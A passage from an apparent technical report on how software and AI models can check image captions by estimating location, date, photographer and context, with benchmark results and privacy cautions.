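$$d=2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\phi_2-\phi_1}{2}+\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

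Here $r$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

The fourth step works because, if the caption is true, the gap between the claimed location and the model's estimate is the model's error. Haas and colleagues measured this error for PIGEON on Street View scenes and for a sister model, PIGEOTTO, on IM2GPS3k, a general set of photographs. The table gives the share of estimates that missed by more than each distance, which is also the share of true captions that would show a larger gap than that.

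| Gap larger than | Street View scenes | General photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 94.6% | 88.7% |
| 25 km | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| 200 km | 21.7% | 46.2% |
| 750 km | 5.5% | 27.6% |
| 2,500 km | 1.4% | 14.7% |

In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT said a picture of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was taken on a street in Tel Aviv, about 4,000 km away. If a second model had estimated Glasgow, the distance between the two answers would have been strong evidence against Tel Aviv, because fewer than 1.4% of true captions on Street View scenes would produce a gap that large.

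A caption placing the Noordwijk photograph in Scheveningen would pass the test, because it is wrong by less than 20 km and most true captions in the table would show a gap larger than 25 km. Matching would reveal the error, since Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier and the one in the photograph is among dunes.

The two columns also show why a single cutoff is risky. If software flagged every gap above 2,500 km, it would wrongly flag about 14 of every 1,000 true captions on Street View scenes, but 147 of every 1,000 on general photographs. These figures are from 2023, and newer models should do better. But Mythos Preview missed by more than 37 km half the time, so a gap of that size is still no evidence against a caption. Developers need to measure the error on the kind of picture they will check. News photographs may be harder than either set, since many show faces, crowds or rooms. If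 a picture shows the inside of a cargo plane, the software should not estimate a location.

In newer tests, models were again better at identifying the general area than the exact place. Mao and colleagues asked models to name the country, state, city or street where a scene was. The five best models named the correct country 81.5% to 88.9% of the time, but the correct street only 27.3% to 45.5% of the time. There were just 11 street questions, so these models got three to five of them right.

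An estimate that agrees with the caption is modest support for the region only, because people who miscaption a picture often choose a place that looks right. If a photograph of ruins in Homs were captioned as Aleppo, the caption would be off by about 170 km, well within many models' normal error. A large gap between the estimate and the caption doesn't prove the caption wrong, but it is a good reason to pay for an image search or to compare the picture with satellite imagery of the claimed spot.

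### Where the estimates are weakest

Mao and colleagues note that Street View has little or no imagery in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. An investigator matching a street there has to use satellite images, local services such as Baidu's, or other people's photographs. Satellite images show roofs and road layouts but not shopfronts, so a match may depend on fewer features. Tests built from Street View also contain almost no pictures from these places, so the tests' error figures may not apply to a photograph from a country such as Sudan.

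Haas and colleagues also tested PIGEOTTO on GWS15k, where 92% of the locations were at least 100 metres from any photograph in the model's main training collection. It placed 85.1% of these within 2,500 km, almost the same as on IM2GPS3k, but only 0.7% within 1 km, down from 11.3%. GWS15k is also all Street View, which PIGEOTTO never trained on, so unfamiliar locations may not explain the whole drop. The results fit the idea that finding the exact spot depends heavily on having seen nearby pictures, while recognising the part of the world does not.

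High scores on old public test sets call for caution for the same reason. GeoSeer is advertised as placing 67% of the photos in IM2GPS3k within 1 km of where they were taken, according to 澎湃新闻, but developers have had access to those photos for years.

Evidence on how accuracy varies by region is still patchy. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), which introduced a test partly to measure this, describes geographic bias as underexplored. Anthropic balanced its photographs by continent but gives only overall errors in its article. In 2026, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues used private photographs from 13 European countries and Mexico for the test in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*. Gemini 3 Pro named the exact town or place for 66% of them, came within 50 km for 78%, and named the right country for 93%. The figures are impressive for Europe, but the researchers warn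 against applying them to the whole world.

The results may also cover only 41 photographs, not the 100 that Di Gisi and colleagues describe. Of the 108 percentages in their tables, 105 are ones that a set of 41 would produce, and the other three are only a point off.

#### Misleading signs

Text in a picture is often the best clue to where it was taken, but it can also mislead a model. One of Anthropic's photographs showed a pub called the "Stags Head" in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both fixed on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, and Opus 5 eventually chose Melbourne. Either estimate would have made the distance test flag a true caption, since Wellington is more than 11,000 km from Cape Town. Checking one model's answer against the other's would not have helped much, because both had made the same mistake. Grok's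 research mode made a similar error with the "Venice Beach" shirt in a picture of Valencia.

Smaller pieces of text can have the same effect. Di Gisi and colleagues describe a photograph of the harbour at Marzamemi, Sicily. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it in Tyre, Lebanon, under one prompt and in Crete under another. Palm trees, warm light and small boats fit all three places. The marking "1370 YK" on a jet ski reinforced the first error, and a misread boat registration contributed to the second.

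A checker can catch this by covering the text in the picture and asking the model again. If the estimate changes from New Zealand to South Africa, it depended on the sign, and the checker should treat both places as candidates and compare the picture with street imagery from each. If the estimate stays the same, other features support it. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors this method would catch, and covering the text would sometimes remove the only useful clue.

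The photographs that mislead a model may not be the ones people find difficult. 澎湃新闻's fact-checkers rated the difficulty of their ten photographs before the test. Gemini placed the one they considered easiest, a bus stop beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, in Japan. All six tools came within 1 km on a photograph from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated only moderately easy. A developer therefore can't rely on human judgment to decide which pictures are safe to check automatically.

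### The privacy cost

The same check can reveal where a user lives. Alan Ritter, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-4 Vision, the company described it as poor at geolocation beyond recognising cities and famous monuments. Georgia Tech reports that he and his colleagues found it was better than that. *La police utilise l'IA pour localiser des logements* describes how police use Raven, a tool formerly called GeoSpy, to locate homes even from indoor photographs, sometimes from a picture of a washing machine.

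Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification, tracking, data leakage and gendered threats among the risks of working out where a photo was taken. Haas and colleagues withheld their trained models because of such dangers, although in 2023 the models were rarely accurate to the street.

Software should estimate where a picture was taken only when a caption or a model's answer names a place, because otherwise there is no claim to test. Estimating the location of every picture people uploaded would build up a record of homes, schools and clinics. To test "this is in Kenya", a program can save only whether the estimate is far outside Kenya and delete the coordinates. Street-level matching could be reserved for pictures that a newsroom intends to publish or that are already public. Sending a private photograph to an outside geolocation service or image search also discloses it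 to another company, whatever the checker deletes afterwards.

Privacy also makes the error harder to measure. A fair test needs unpublished photographs with known locations, which tend to come from people's own phones. Di Gisi and colleagues had to discard many of theirs because they contained sensitive personal details.

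## Checking when a picture was taken and who took it

Once verifiers know where a photograph was taken, they can compare its buildings, weather and shadows with records for that spot. They seldom get an exact date this way, but they can often narrow it to a range and refute any caption that gives a date outside it. Finding the photographer usually means talking to someone, since the best evidence may be in one person's memory and on their phone.

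### Earliest and latest possible dates

The earliest copy online sets the latest possible date, because nobody can upload a picture before it exists. Things visible in the picture set the earliest possible date. Suppose a street scene includes a tram line that opened in March 2019 and a car model that went on sale in May 2021, and the oldest copy online is from June 2023. The picture must have been taken between May 2021 and June 2023. If satellite images show that one of the buildings in the picture was gone by August 2022, the range ends in that month instead. A caption that dates the picture to 2024 is false, and one that dates it to spring 2022 is possible but unproven.

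If $a_i$ is the date when each visible thing first existed, and $b_j$ is each date by which the picture must already have existed, the date of capture $t$ satisfies

$$\max_i a_i\le t\le\min_j b_j.$$

Software can easily compute this range, but a single mistake can make it wrong. If a model mistakes a 2015 car for a 2024 one, the software takes 2024 as the earliest possible date and rejects true captions that give earlier dates. It is therefore safer to require a second clue before rejecting a caption.

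Models are also unreliable about when obscure buildings went up. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the construction date to within five years for 58% of buildings with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views, but for only 24% of those with fewer than 100. For an ordinary block of flats, a series of satellite images is a better guide than a model's estimate. If a picture includes a poster for a concert on 5 May, that shows only that it was taken after the poster was printed, because people put posters up weeks ahead and leave them up afterwards.

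Urbani warns that Facebook and Twitter showed upload times in the viewer's time zone, so software should store them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

Weather records can narrow the range further. If it rained all day at the claimed place, a dry street under a clear sky counts strongly against the caption, though a distant weather station can miss a local shower. A match between the picture and the records is much weaker evidence when the weather is common. If six days in ten were sunny that month, a match on sunshine multiplies the odds in favour of the caption by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A match on snow, in a town that gets it one day in twenty, could multiply them by up to 20.

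### Telling the time from a shadow

A shadow's length depends on the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon. For an upright object on level ground,

$$\tan(\text{elevation})=\frac{\text{height}}{\text{shadow length}}.$$

If a 2 m post casts a 3 m shadow, the sun is 33.7° above the horizon. The angle depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so a verifier can measure both in pixels without knowing the post's real height.

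The elevation depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day:

$$\sin(\text{elevation})=\sin(\text{latitude})\sin(\text{declination})+\cos(\text{latitude})\cos(\text{declination})\cos(\text{hour angle}).$$

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It is 0° at the equinoxes and about 23.4° north or south at the solstices. The hour angle is 0° at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15° an hour.

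At 40° N on an equinox, the first term is zero. The cosine of the hour angle is then 0.555/0.766 = 0.724, so the hour angle is 43.6°. That is 2 hours 54 minutes from noon, so the time was about 09:06 or 14:54. At noon the sun would have been at 50° and the post's shadow only 1.7 m long, so the picture can't have been taken then.

These are solar times, which can differ from clock times by more than an hour. NOAA's *General Solar Position Calculations* gives a correction for the time zone, the longitude and a small seasonal drift. In Madrid on 20 March the correction is about 83 minutes, so the local clock times would be roughly 10:30 and 16:15. Software that skipped this step would wrongly reject a caption that gave the time as "half past ten".

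#### Two times and two dates

A verifier can tell morning from afternoon by the shadow's direction, but not by its length alone. At 40° N on the equinox, the post's shadow points north-west at 09:06 and north-east at 14:54. The verifier also has to know which way the camera faced, usually from matching the scene to a map.

A shadow usually matches two dates in a year, because the sun reaches each declination twice, except at the solstices. Its declination is nearly the same on 20 April and 22 August, for example, so a vertical post casts nearly the same shadow at the same solar time on both days. If a copy of the photo was uploaded in June, that would rule out August of that year.

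How precisely a shadow can date a picture depends on the season. Around an equinox, the noon sun's elevation changes by about 0.4° a day, so a 1° measurement error shifts the date by two or three days. Around the June solstice, it stays within 1° of its peak for about five weeks.

Captions often give a date without a time, which makes the test much weaker. A 2 m post casts a 3 m shadow when the sun is 33.7° above the horizon. At 40° N, the sun reaches that height at some point on every day from early February to early November, so the shadow can rule out a December date but not a June one.

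#### Bellingcat's method and tool

Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) tests the use of shadows to estimate time on a photograph from Jerusalem with a known time. The investigator measured a guard and his shadow, then adjusted the time in SunCalc, a website that simulates the sun's position, until the ratio of height to shadow length matched. The estimated time was 09:37, and the camera had recorded 09:43.

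To calculate the time from a shadow's length, the investigator must know the place and date, the camera must view both the object and its shadow roughly side-on, the ground must be level, and the lens must not distort the scene much. In a video still from Zabid, Yemen, a man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which gave a time of 16:14. The ratio would have been 1.51 fifteen minutes earlier and 2.02 fifteen minutes later. Bellingcat recommends giving a window like this instead of a single time.

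Near midday the window needs to be much wider, because shadows change length slowly then. At 40° N on the equinox, a shadow takes about 80 minutes after noon to become 15% longer. A 15% measuring error could therefore shift a midday estimate by well over an hour, compared with about a quarter of an hour for the Yemen estimate.

Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a free tool, reverses the calculation. The user enters a date, a time, an object's height and its shadow's length, and the tool maps every place on Earth where that shadow could occur. These places form a ring around the point where the sun is overhead. When the sun is 33.7° above the horizon, the ring is about 6,300 km from that point. A wider band around the ring allows for measurement errors of up to 20%.

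A verifier can check a caption by entering its date and time and seeing whether the claimed place falls inside the band. If it doesn't, then the date, the time, the place or the measurement is wrong, though the tool can't show which. If the place is inside the band, that only weakly supports the caption, because the band crosses many countries. The tool also doesn't give the shadow's direction, so the user has to check that separately.

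A program can run all the calculations, even for every minute of a year. Measuring the picture is harder to automate, because someone has to choose an object that really is upright, find the tip of its shadow, judge whether the ground slopes, and correct for the camera's angle. According to Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* (2025), no current method gives an exact time without some approximation, although two photographs of the same scene might remove part of the error. A model could suggest the points to measure, but a person should confirm them before anyone relies on the result.

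### How well models date photographs

In the 2024 5Pils tests, models given the text of web pages found through an image search named the exact date for 7.6% of photographs at best, the right month for 13.9% and the right year for 19.8%. Chatbots in the Tow Center test also did worse on dates than on places.

Tonglet and colleagues also scored each answer as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the error in years. The best average score was 0.394, which they interpret as an error of about a year and a half. The real average error was probably larger. For example, if one answer is exactly right and another is nine years off, the average score is 0.55, which converts to an error of 0.8 years, but the average error is actually 4.5 years. The score also penalizes abstention, as GeoGuessr points do.

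GPT-4's share of exact dates fell from 7.6% to 6.3% when the picture was added to the text. Tonglet and colleagues think that a model's reading of a picture can override a correct date on a page. The drop is small, but it is a reason to extract dates from the pages in a separate step and then compare them with the picture.

#### Season and time of day

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can infer from the picture alone, using 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, mostly without landmarks or text. It compares the models with geology and geography graduates. The middle column shows the best model score for each question. Those scores don't all come from the same model, so the column looks better than any single model's results.

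| Question | Best model | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 65.8% | 86.6% |
| Month | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| Part of the day, such as morning or sunset | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Time to within an hour | 33.7% | 57.9% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best scores for season and month. GPT-5.2, a later model, named the right month only 19.2% of the time. Even if software used o4-mini to guess the season and flagged every caption that gave a different one, it would wrongly flag about a third of the correct captions.

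The errors suggest that the models weren't working out the sun's position. When sunlight or shadows were the main clue, GPT-5-mini named the right season 60.5% of the time but got the time to within an hour less than 25% of the time. At night, guesses clustered around popular times such as 20:30. Models also confused sunrise with sunset, which have similar colours, and in one case the estimate was off by about 11 hours as a result. Wasi and colleagues found that the models were overconfident on detailed questions about time, so the shadow calculation is still needed even when a model states high confidence.

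#### The year

Models seem better at placing a picture in the right period. In *GTPred*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) tested them without web access on 370 photographs from a guessing game, spanning more than 120 years. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.876 out of 1 for the year and GPT-5.1 scored 0.734. These scores measure how close the guesses were to the true year, but the paper doesn't give the number of years at which an answer scores zero. A score of 0.876 would mean a typical error of just over a year if that number were 10, or about six years if it were 50.

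Telling models where a photo was taken did little to help them find the year. GPT-5.1's combined score for answer and reasoning rose slightly, from 0.517 to 0.543, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse. This makes sense because knowing the country does little to narrow down the decade, whereas the shadow calculation requires a latitude. Small details often help more. Joke signs about a member of the Beatles helped date one photograph of a rally to 1966, but GPT-5.1 missed this clue and also got the location wrong.

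Faces can also help date older pictures. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) describes a system that identifies people whose birth years are known, estimates how old they look, and combines the results. If a politician born in 1950 looks about 60, the picture was probably taken around 2010. This method could show that a picture with a new caption is decades old, but it is too imprecise to tell whether a rally happened last year or this year.

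#### When no earlier copy turns up

If an image search finds nothing, software can look for news articles about the same event. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) compares a picture with 88,859 articles from The New York Times and The Guardian and ranks them by how well they fit. A small multimodal model then uses the top three articles, with their dates and locations, as evidence of when and where the picture was taken. Adding the articles raised the highest share of exact dates from 3.2% to 4.8%, and the share of exact locations reached 35.5%. In a sample of 50 pictures, 36 dates and 15 locations were wrong.

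Many articles describe similar events in the same city, which may be why the place was easier to identify than the day. A wrong article can also introduce errors. In the sample, using the articles corrected five wrong locations but replaced six correct ones with wrong ones.

Identifying the event first may be a better way to date a picture. In the 5Pils tests, GPT-4 failed to date a picture of Jean-Bédel Bokassa's coronation even though a page named the event, which has a well-known date. For such cases, the system in *COVE* writes up to three questions about the event and looks for answers on Wikipedia. This raised its date score on fact-checked pictures from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 100, which is still very low.

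Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests and may do better. Still, a date based only on a model's impression of a picture is best treated as a lead, because none of these results would justify rejecting a caption on the strength of such a date alone.

### Finding the photographer

Verifiers start by tracing the first person to upload the picture. A post's web address often ends in a unique identifier, and Urbani suggests pasting that identifier into a search engine to see where else the post appears. Searching for the post's exact wording can reveal other accounts that published the same text. Verifiers then check whether the account holder could plausibly have been near the event. But the earliest public uploader may have received the picture in a private chat, so software should label this person "earliest known uploader" rather than "photographer".

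The verifier next contacts the person who posted the picture, asks whether they took it, and asks them to email the original file, which may still have its Exif data. The verifier can also ask for the frames taken just before and after. Someone who only downloaded the picture is unlikely to have these, though an image generator might now produce convincing ones.

A verifier can interview the source about things that aren't in the picture, such as what stood behind the camera or across the road, and compare the answers with a map. In Urbani's grid, the top grade for location depends on the source confirming other landmarks in view. For the photographer's identity, the answers have to agree with the Exif data, weather reports and the person's online history.

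*Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reviews methods that estimate when a picture was taken by comparing it with trusted pictures from the same camera, arranged by date. Traces that change as the camera ages can show roughly where the doubtful picture belongs in the series. Such a series is rarely available without the camera owner's help.

A program could send the messages, but it would have trouble with the rest of this work. The evidence may not be public until somebody asks for it, and a useful follow-up question depends on the last answer. A witness may also want to know who is asking and whether their name will stay private. In a war, a careless message could expose them to arrest or worse.

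The task is much easier for a published news photograph. If a model names a photographer, software can search for the name with the agency and compare the picture on the credit page with the query image. This would confirm Ramon Brockington as the photographer of the cargo-plane picture without a phone call.

#### Low scores for the source

Models did very badly at identifying a picture's source in the 5Pils tests. The best scores were 8.06 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference answer, and 6.46 on METEOR, which also accepts related word forms. GPT-4 scored 2.78 and 2.37 when given only the picture. The best ROUGE-L score for location was much higher, at 28.65.

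A picture seldom shows who took it, so the model depends on a credit line in the pages it receives. Better retrieval would probably help but may not be enough. When Tonglet and colleagues supplied the original versions of altered pictures, where these were available online, the ROUGE-L score for the source rose only from 6.3 to 9.3.

Some reference answers name a website or outlet instead of the photographer, as with the cargo plane, so the scores also understate what models can do, though it is unclear by how much. For a photograph of a joint US-Ethiopian military exercise, the reference answer is "Addis Standard", a news outlet that posted the photograph on Twitter.

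Tonglet and colleagues say that automated systems should not profile people on social media to find the source, and warn that publishing the result could put someone in danger. A checker can follow this advice by reading only the credits and signed records attached to published copies. If these don't name a photographer, the checker should decline to answer and leave any further search to a journalist.

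### Why someone took the picture

Motivation is even harder to check because an honest interview may be the only direct evidence. Urbani suggests asking whether the photographer was there by accident, came to record a particular point of view, or belongs to a group with an interest in the event. Earlier posts can make one explanation more likely, for example if they show that the photographer was on holiday nearby or worked in the area. Belonging to a campaign group doesn't show why someone took the picture or make the picture false.

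The 5Pils scores for motivation look better than those for source, with a best ROUGE-L of 19.96. But the reference answers mostly name the event, as in "to showcase the US-Ethiopia joint military exercise", so a model can get credit for recognising a military exercise without identifying the photographer's reasons.

BERTScore, another of the measures, uses a language model to compare the meaning of two answers. The best BERTScore for motivation was 74.7, but the model Llava scored 68.5 from the picture alone, even though its ROUGE-L score was only 7.12. A high BERTScore may therefore show little more than that both answers are plausible reasons for taking a news photograph.

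When a model describes a photographer's motivation, it helps to separate claims about the event from claims about intent. "The photographer was covering a flood" includes a claim about the event, which software can check against dated pages and other pictures. "The photographer wanted to embarrass the government" is a claim about intent. For this, software can look for a statement by the photographer or their employer and report it as their explanation, but it should abstain if it finds none.

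## Comparing a caption with the evidence and reaching a verdict

After a program has searched for copies of a picture, estimated where it was taken and narrowed down the date, it still has to decide whether a caption, or a model's answer, agrees with those findings. Some systems score how well the words fit the picture. Others first try to establish the picture's true context and then compare the words with that, as fact-checkers do. The second approach makes more sense, but on real cases software seldom gets the context right and often gives a verdict when it should abstain.

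### Scoring how well the words fit

A fit score needs only the caption and the picture. In the simplest version, the score is the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. A caption about a football match would get a low score against a photograph of a flood.

In *UNMATCH*, Li, Lian and colleagues (2026) describe software that compares captions with pictures in finer detail. It divides the picture into 196 patches, then finds the patch that best matches each word and the word that best matches each patch. A word with no good match, such as "helicopter" in the caption of a picture without one, counts as evidence against the caption. They tested the software on 838 captioned pictures from the fact-checking site Snopes, 641 of them with false claims. The software scored 69.8 out of 100 on F1, averaged over true and false claims, while a model given only the words scored 57.9.

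The caption "IAF C 17 with 800 people airlifted" fits the cargo-plane picture very well because the picture shows a C-17 full of people, but no patch of a photograph shows the year it was taken.

### Establishing the context first

COVE, the system described in *COVE*, fills in a record of the picture's true context before it judges the caption. It works in six steps:

1. The software runs a reverse image search and collects the captions of matching pictures. It also searches for the words of the caption and keeps any result whose picture is nearly identical to the query.
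2. It looks for people, products and landmarks that have Wikipedia pages. The candidates are the names in the caption and the closest matches from an index of about six million entries.
3. LlavaNext, a multimodal model, describes the whole picture, the people in it, and individual objects cropped from it.
4. Llama 3, a language model, reads this evidence and answers a question about each of seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It can answer "Unknown".
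5. If the date or location is still missing, Llama 3 writes questions about the other items and looks for answers on Wikipedia.
6. Llama 3 compares the caption with the record and judges it accurate or out of context.

The first four items come from First Draft's five pillars, and the image search covers provenance. The other three items are useful because captions often name a person, an object or an event.

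Three rules can also produce a verdict straight after the first step. One accepts a caption if a page with the same picture has exactly the same caption. This works for newspaper photographs, but it would accept a false caption that others had copied word for word.

### Good scores on artificial cases, poor scores on real ones

*COVE* compares the system with three earlier ones on two datasets. The first, NewsCLIPpings, is artificial. Its creators used software to mix captioned photographs from four large news outlets, pairing captions with similar photographs from other stories. The second, 5Pils-OOC, has 624 pictures from real fact checks. Each comes with the false caption that circulated and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote from the fact-checkers' findings. Half the captions in each dataset are true, so guessing would score 50%.

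| System | NewsCLIPpings | Real cases | True captions accepted (real cases) | False captions caught (real cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| COVE's language model, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

COVE had the best score on real cases, but it beat SNIFFER by only 24 captions out of 1,248. SNIFFER accepted about three-quarters of the false captions, while COVE rejected two-thirds of the true ones. Only about 55% of the captions COVE rejected were false, so a rejection was very weak evidence that a caption was false.

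The same language model judged 95.9% of the captions correctly when given the true context. That is an upper bound, because GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from that context. The false captions are a better test, but their context came from articles written to refute them, so it probably always included the fact needed to show they were false.

An analysis of COVE's errors gives stronger evidence that finding the context is the bottleneck. The percentages for a sample of 200 real cases are consistent with a total of 84 errors. Of these, 48 came from a wrong item in the record and 31 from a missing one. Llama 3 reached the wrong verdict from a record that was correct and complete enough in only one case. Irrelevant Wikipedia pages caused 28 of the errors, most often with pictures from Africa and South Asia.

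The comparison step still needs a capable model. A smaller model that the researchers trained on NewsCLIPpings missed 39% of the false captions even when given the true context.

COVE could probably do better now. It used a small version of Llama 3 from 2024, and for the real cases the researchers gave every system only the titles of the web pages, without their text or publication dates. In their 2026 paper on matching pictures with news articles, Tonglet and colleagues still treated COVE as the best method for establishing context when an image search finds pages. For the 172 of 624 pictures where the search found none, a small multimodal model with three retrieved news articles beat COVE by more than 8 points out of 100 on a combined score for date and place.

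#### Using the record again

A context record can help check later claims about the same picture, which matters if many users ask chatbots about it. *COVE* reports a small experiment in which students judged 90 new captions for 30 pictures, at first knowing only that an older caption was false. One group of three got 34% right, then 86% after reading COVE's records. Another group improved from 39% to 60% after reading SNIFFER's explanations, which tended to cover only what was wrong with the older caption.

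A student who rejected every new caption would have scored 76%, because 68 of them were false. Students scored higher than that with COVE's records, so the records did help, but they scored lower with SNIFFER's explanations. COVE's records would probably help less in real cases, because the pictures came from NewsCLIPpings and the researchers used only cases that the systems had judged correctly.

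### Why artificial mismatches are easy to catch

*Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) presents AITR, which had the highest score on NewsCLIPpings, but warns against trusting such scores. The similarity between picture and caption was enough by itself to classify 81% of the pairs correctly. Adding five more similarities involving pictures and text found online raised this to 90%. A simple classifier did almost as well after training on 710 examples.

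The reason is how the dataset was built. A photograph's original caption usually fits it better than a caption from another story, even a similar one. The photographs also come from popular news sites, so searching for the original caption often returns the original article and the same picture. A classifier can therefore learn to accept whatever matches its search results without checking the caption's facts.

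Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried their systems on VERITE, a set of 1,000 real examples. In 324 of them, someone had attached a true text to the wrong picture. In another 338, the text described the right picture but gave a false person, date or event. The table shows median similarities, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the software compares | NewsCLIPpings, true | NewsCLIPpings, mismatched | VERITE, true | VERITE, false detail |
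|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Picture and an image found with the caption | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Caption and text found with the picture | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The first two measures barely differed between true captions and those with a false detail. The third was misleading, because the false captions were closer than the true ones to the text found online. This may be because pages that repeat or debunk a false claim tend to use its wording. The two systems caught only 12% and 13% of the captions with a false detail, compared with about 70% of the true texts attached to the wrong picture.

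These systems missed the kind of error a chatbot makes when it gives the wrong date for a real event. A system's NewsCLIPpings score is therefore a poor basis for choosing it to check chatbot answers.

The words of a caption can give the answer away too. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a paper on Nepali and English captions, found that the text alone was often enough in its dataset, largely because of how the researchers had built it. Running a system without the picture is an easy way to find this problem. If the score hardly drops, the test is a poor measure of how well the system checks pictures.

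### Results on real social media posts

In tests by Xiao and colleagues on 2,160 posts from X, SNIFFER judged only 56.1% correctly, and another system trained on NewsCLIPpings scored 52.6%. Their own system, in which GPT-4o searched with both the caption and the picture and then reasoned in several steps, scored 88.8%. That score can't be compared directly with COVE's 58% because the genuine posts came from CNN, Fox News, the BBC and The Guardian, so their claims should be easy to confirm, and the false posts included edited pictures and false text as well as old photographs.

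Papers can report very different scores for the same system on the same posts. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) reports 74.0% for SNIFFER, while Xiao and colleagues got 56.1% on the same test set. Different search results or training may explain the gap, and either would make small differences between papers hard to interpret.

A larger collection, X-POSE, has 5,704 posts with labels based on Community Notes. In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) used it to train TRENT, a small model that compares the caption, the picture and the evidence with one another. TRENT beat GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, but it had been trained on posts from the same collection, and the commercial models presumably had not.

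One X-POSE post shows why it helps to compare facts instead of overall resemblance. It claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp, but the retrieved articles dated the photograph to 1978 and her birth to 1982. A fit score could not detect that the photograph was taken before she was born, but a program that had recorded both dates could reject the claim by comparing them.

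About half of the articles retrieved for X-POSE were newer than the posts. Some of these newer articles may have contained the answer, so scores that include them may overstate how well a system would do on a new claim. The researchers also ran tests with older articles only. The search found nothing relevant for 919 posts. TRENT still classifies such posts as true or false because it has no option to abstain.

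### A contest that also graded the evidence

In the 2026 AVerImaTeC shared task, Cao and colleagues gave systems 352 test claims, each a text with one or more images from a real fact check. For each claim, a system had to choose one of four verdicts, including "not enough evidence", and submit up to ten pieces of evidence to support it. A correct verdict scored nothing unless the system had also found at least 30% of the evidence that human annotators had collected.

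This rule matters because about 78% of the test claims were false, so a program could get that share of the verdicts right by always answering "refuted", without looking at a picture. But the 30% requirement is fairly lenient, because a typical claim had about three pieces of human evidence and finding one was enough.

The winning system, HUMANE, scored 0.55, which means it got about 192 claims right with adequate evidence. The runner-up, ADA-AGGR, was three claims behind. The AIC CTU system scored 0.35 and the organisers' baseline 0.11. HUMANE also got 16 of the 22 claims published after January 2025 right. Its main model's training data ended that month, so it probably wasn't relying on memorised fact checks, though 22 claims is a small sample.

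The results were much worse when the right answer was "not enough evidence":

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| AIC CTU | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Only about 21 claims belonged in the last column, so the baseline's 0.19 represents about four claims and ADA-AGGR's 0.05 represents one. Under the evidence rule, a system that correctly abstained would still get zero if its evidence didn't match what the annotators had found, so HUMANE's 0.00 doesn't prove that it never abstained when it should have. Still, developers had little reason to work on abstention, since 95% of the training claims were false and only 2% lacked enough evidence.

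#### Doubts about the automatic grader

A language model, Gemma 3, checked whether a system's evidence matched the human evidence. To test it, Cao and colleagues had members of the competing teams rate evidence for 100 claims. Gemma 3's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between human raters was higher, but still not very high, at 0.50 to 0.58.

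The grader's scores for HUMANE's evidence had a correlation of about 0.05 with human ratings of completeness. HUMANE had submitted only text, while some of the human evidence included images. The raters often thought the text was enough, but the grader seems to have counted the missing images as a failure to match.

Human raters ranked the systems in largely the same order as the grader did, so the grader's ranking is more trustworthy than its decision about any one claim. A developer who used the same kind of grader to approve individual chatbot answers would be relying on those less trustworthy decisions.

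### Evidence about the topic and evidence about the picture

A page can be relevant to a caption without supporting it. Ni illustrates this with an aerial photograph of a flood and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. A search finds a report that City A flooded, but the report doesn't mention this photograph. The photograph's place and date are still unknown, so a checker should abstain.

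Suppose the search then finds the photograph's original record, which shows that Japan's mapping agency took it over Mabi, Kurashiki, on 9 July 2018. The caption was false all along, but the program had no good reason to call it false until it found the record. Ni therefore separates the question of whether the caption is true from whether the evidence is sufficient to tell, which most systems combine.

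A program needs more evidence to support a caption than to refute it. To support "a flood in City A in 2025", it needs evidence for the event, the place and the date, and evidence that connects them to this picture. One reliable contradiction of an important detail is enough to refute the caption. The 2018 record is enough, even if nobody knows who assembled the image or why, and even if the false caption appears in ten other places.

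#### How SAFE-MR decides

SAFE-MR first splits a caption into separate claims. It compares each with the evidence, gives less weight to unreliable or copied pages, and then computes two numbers. One is $p$, the estimated probability that the caption is false. The other is $s$, the estimated probability that the evidence is sufficient. The uncertainty about the verdict is

$$u=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

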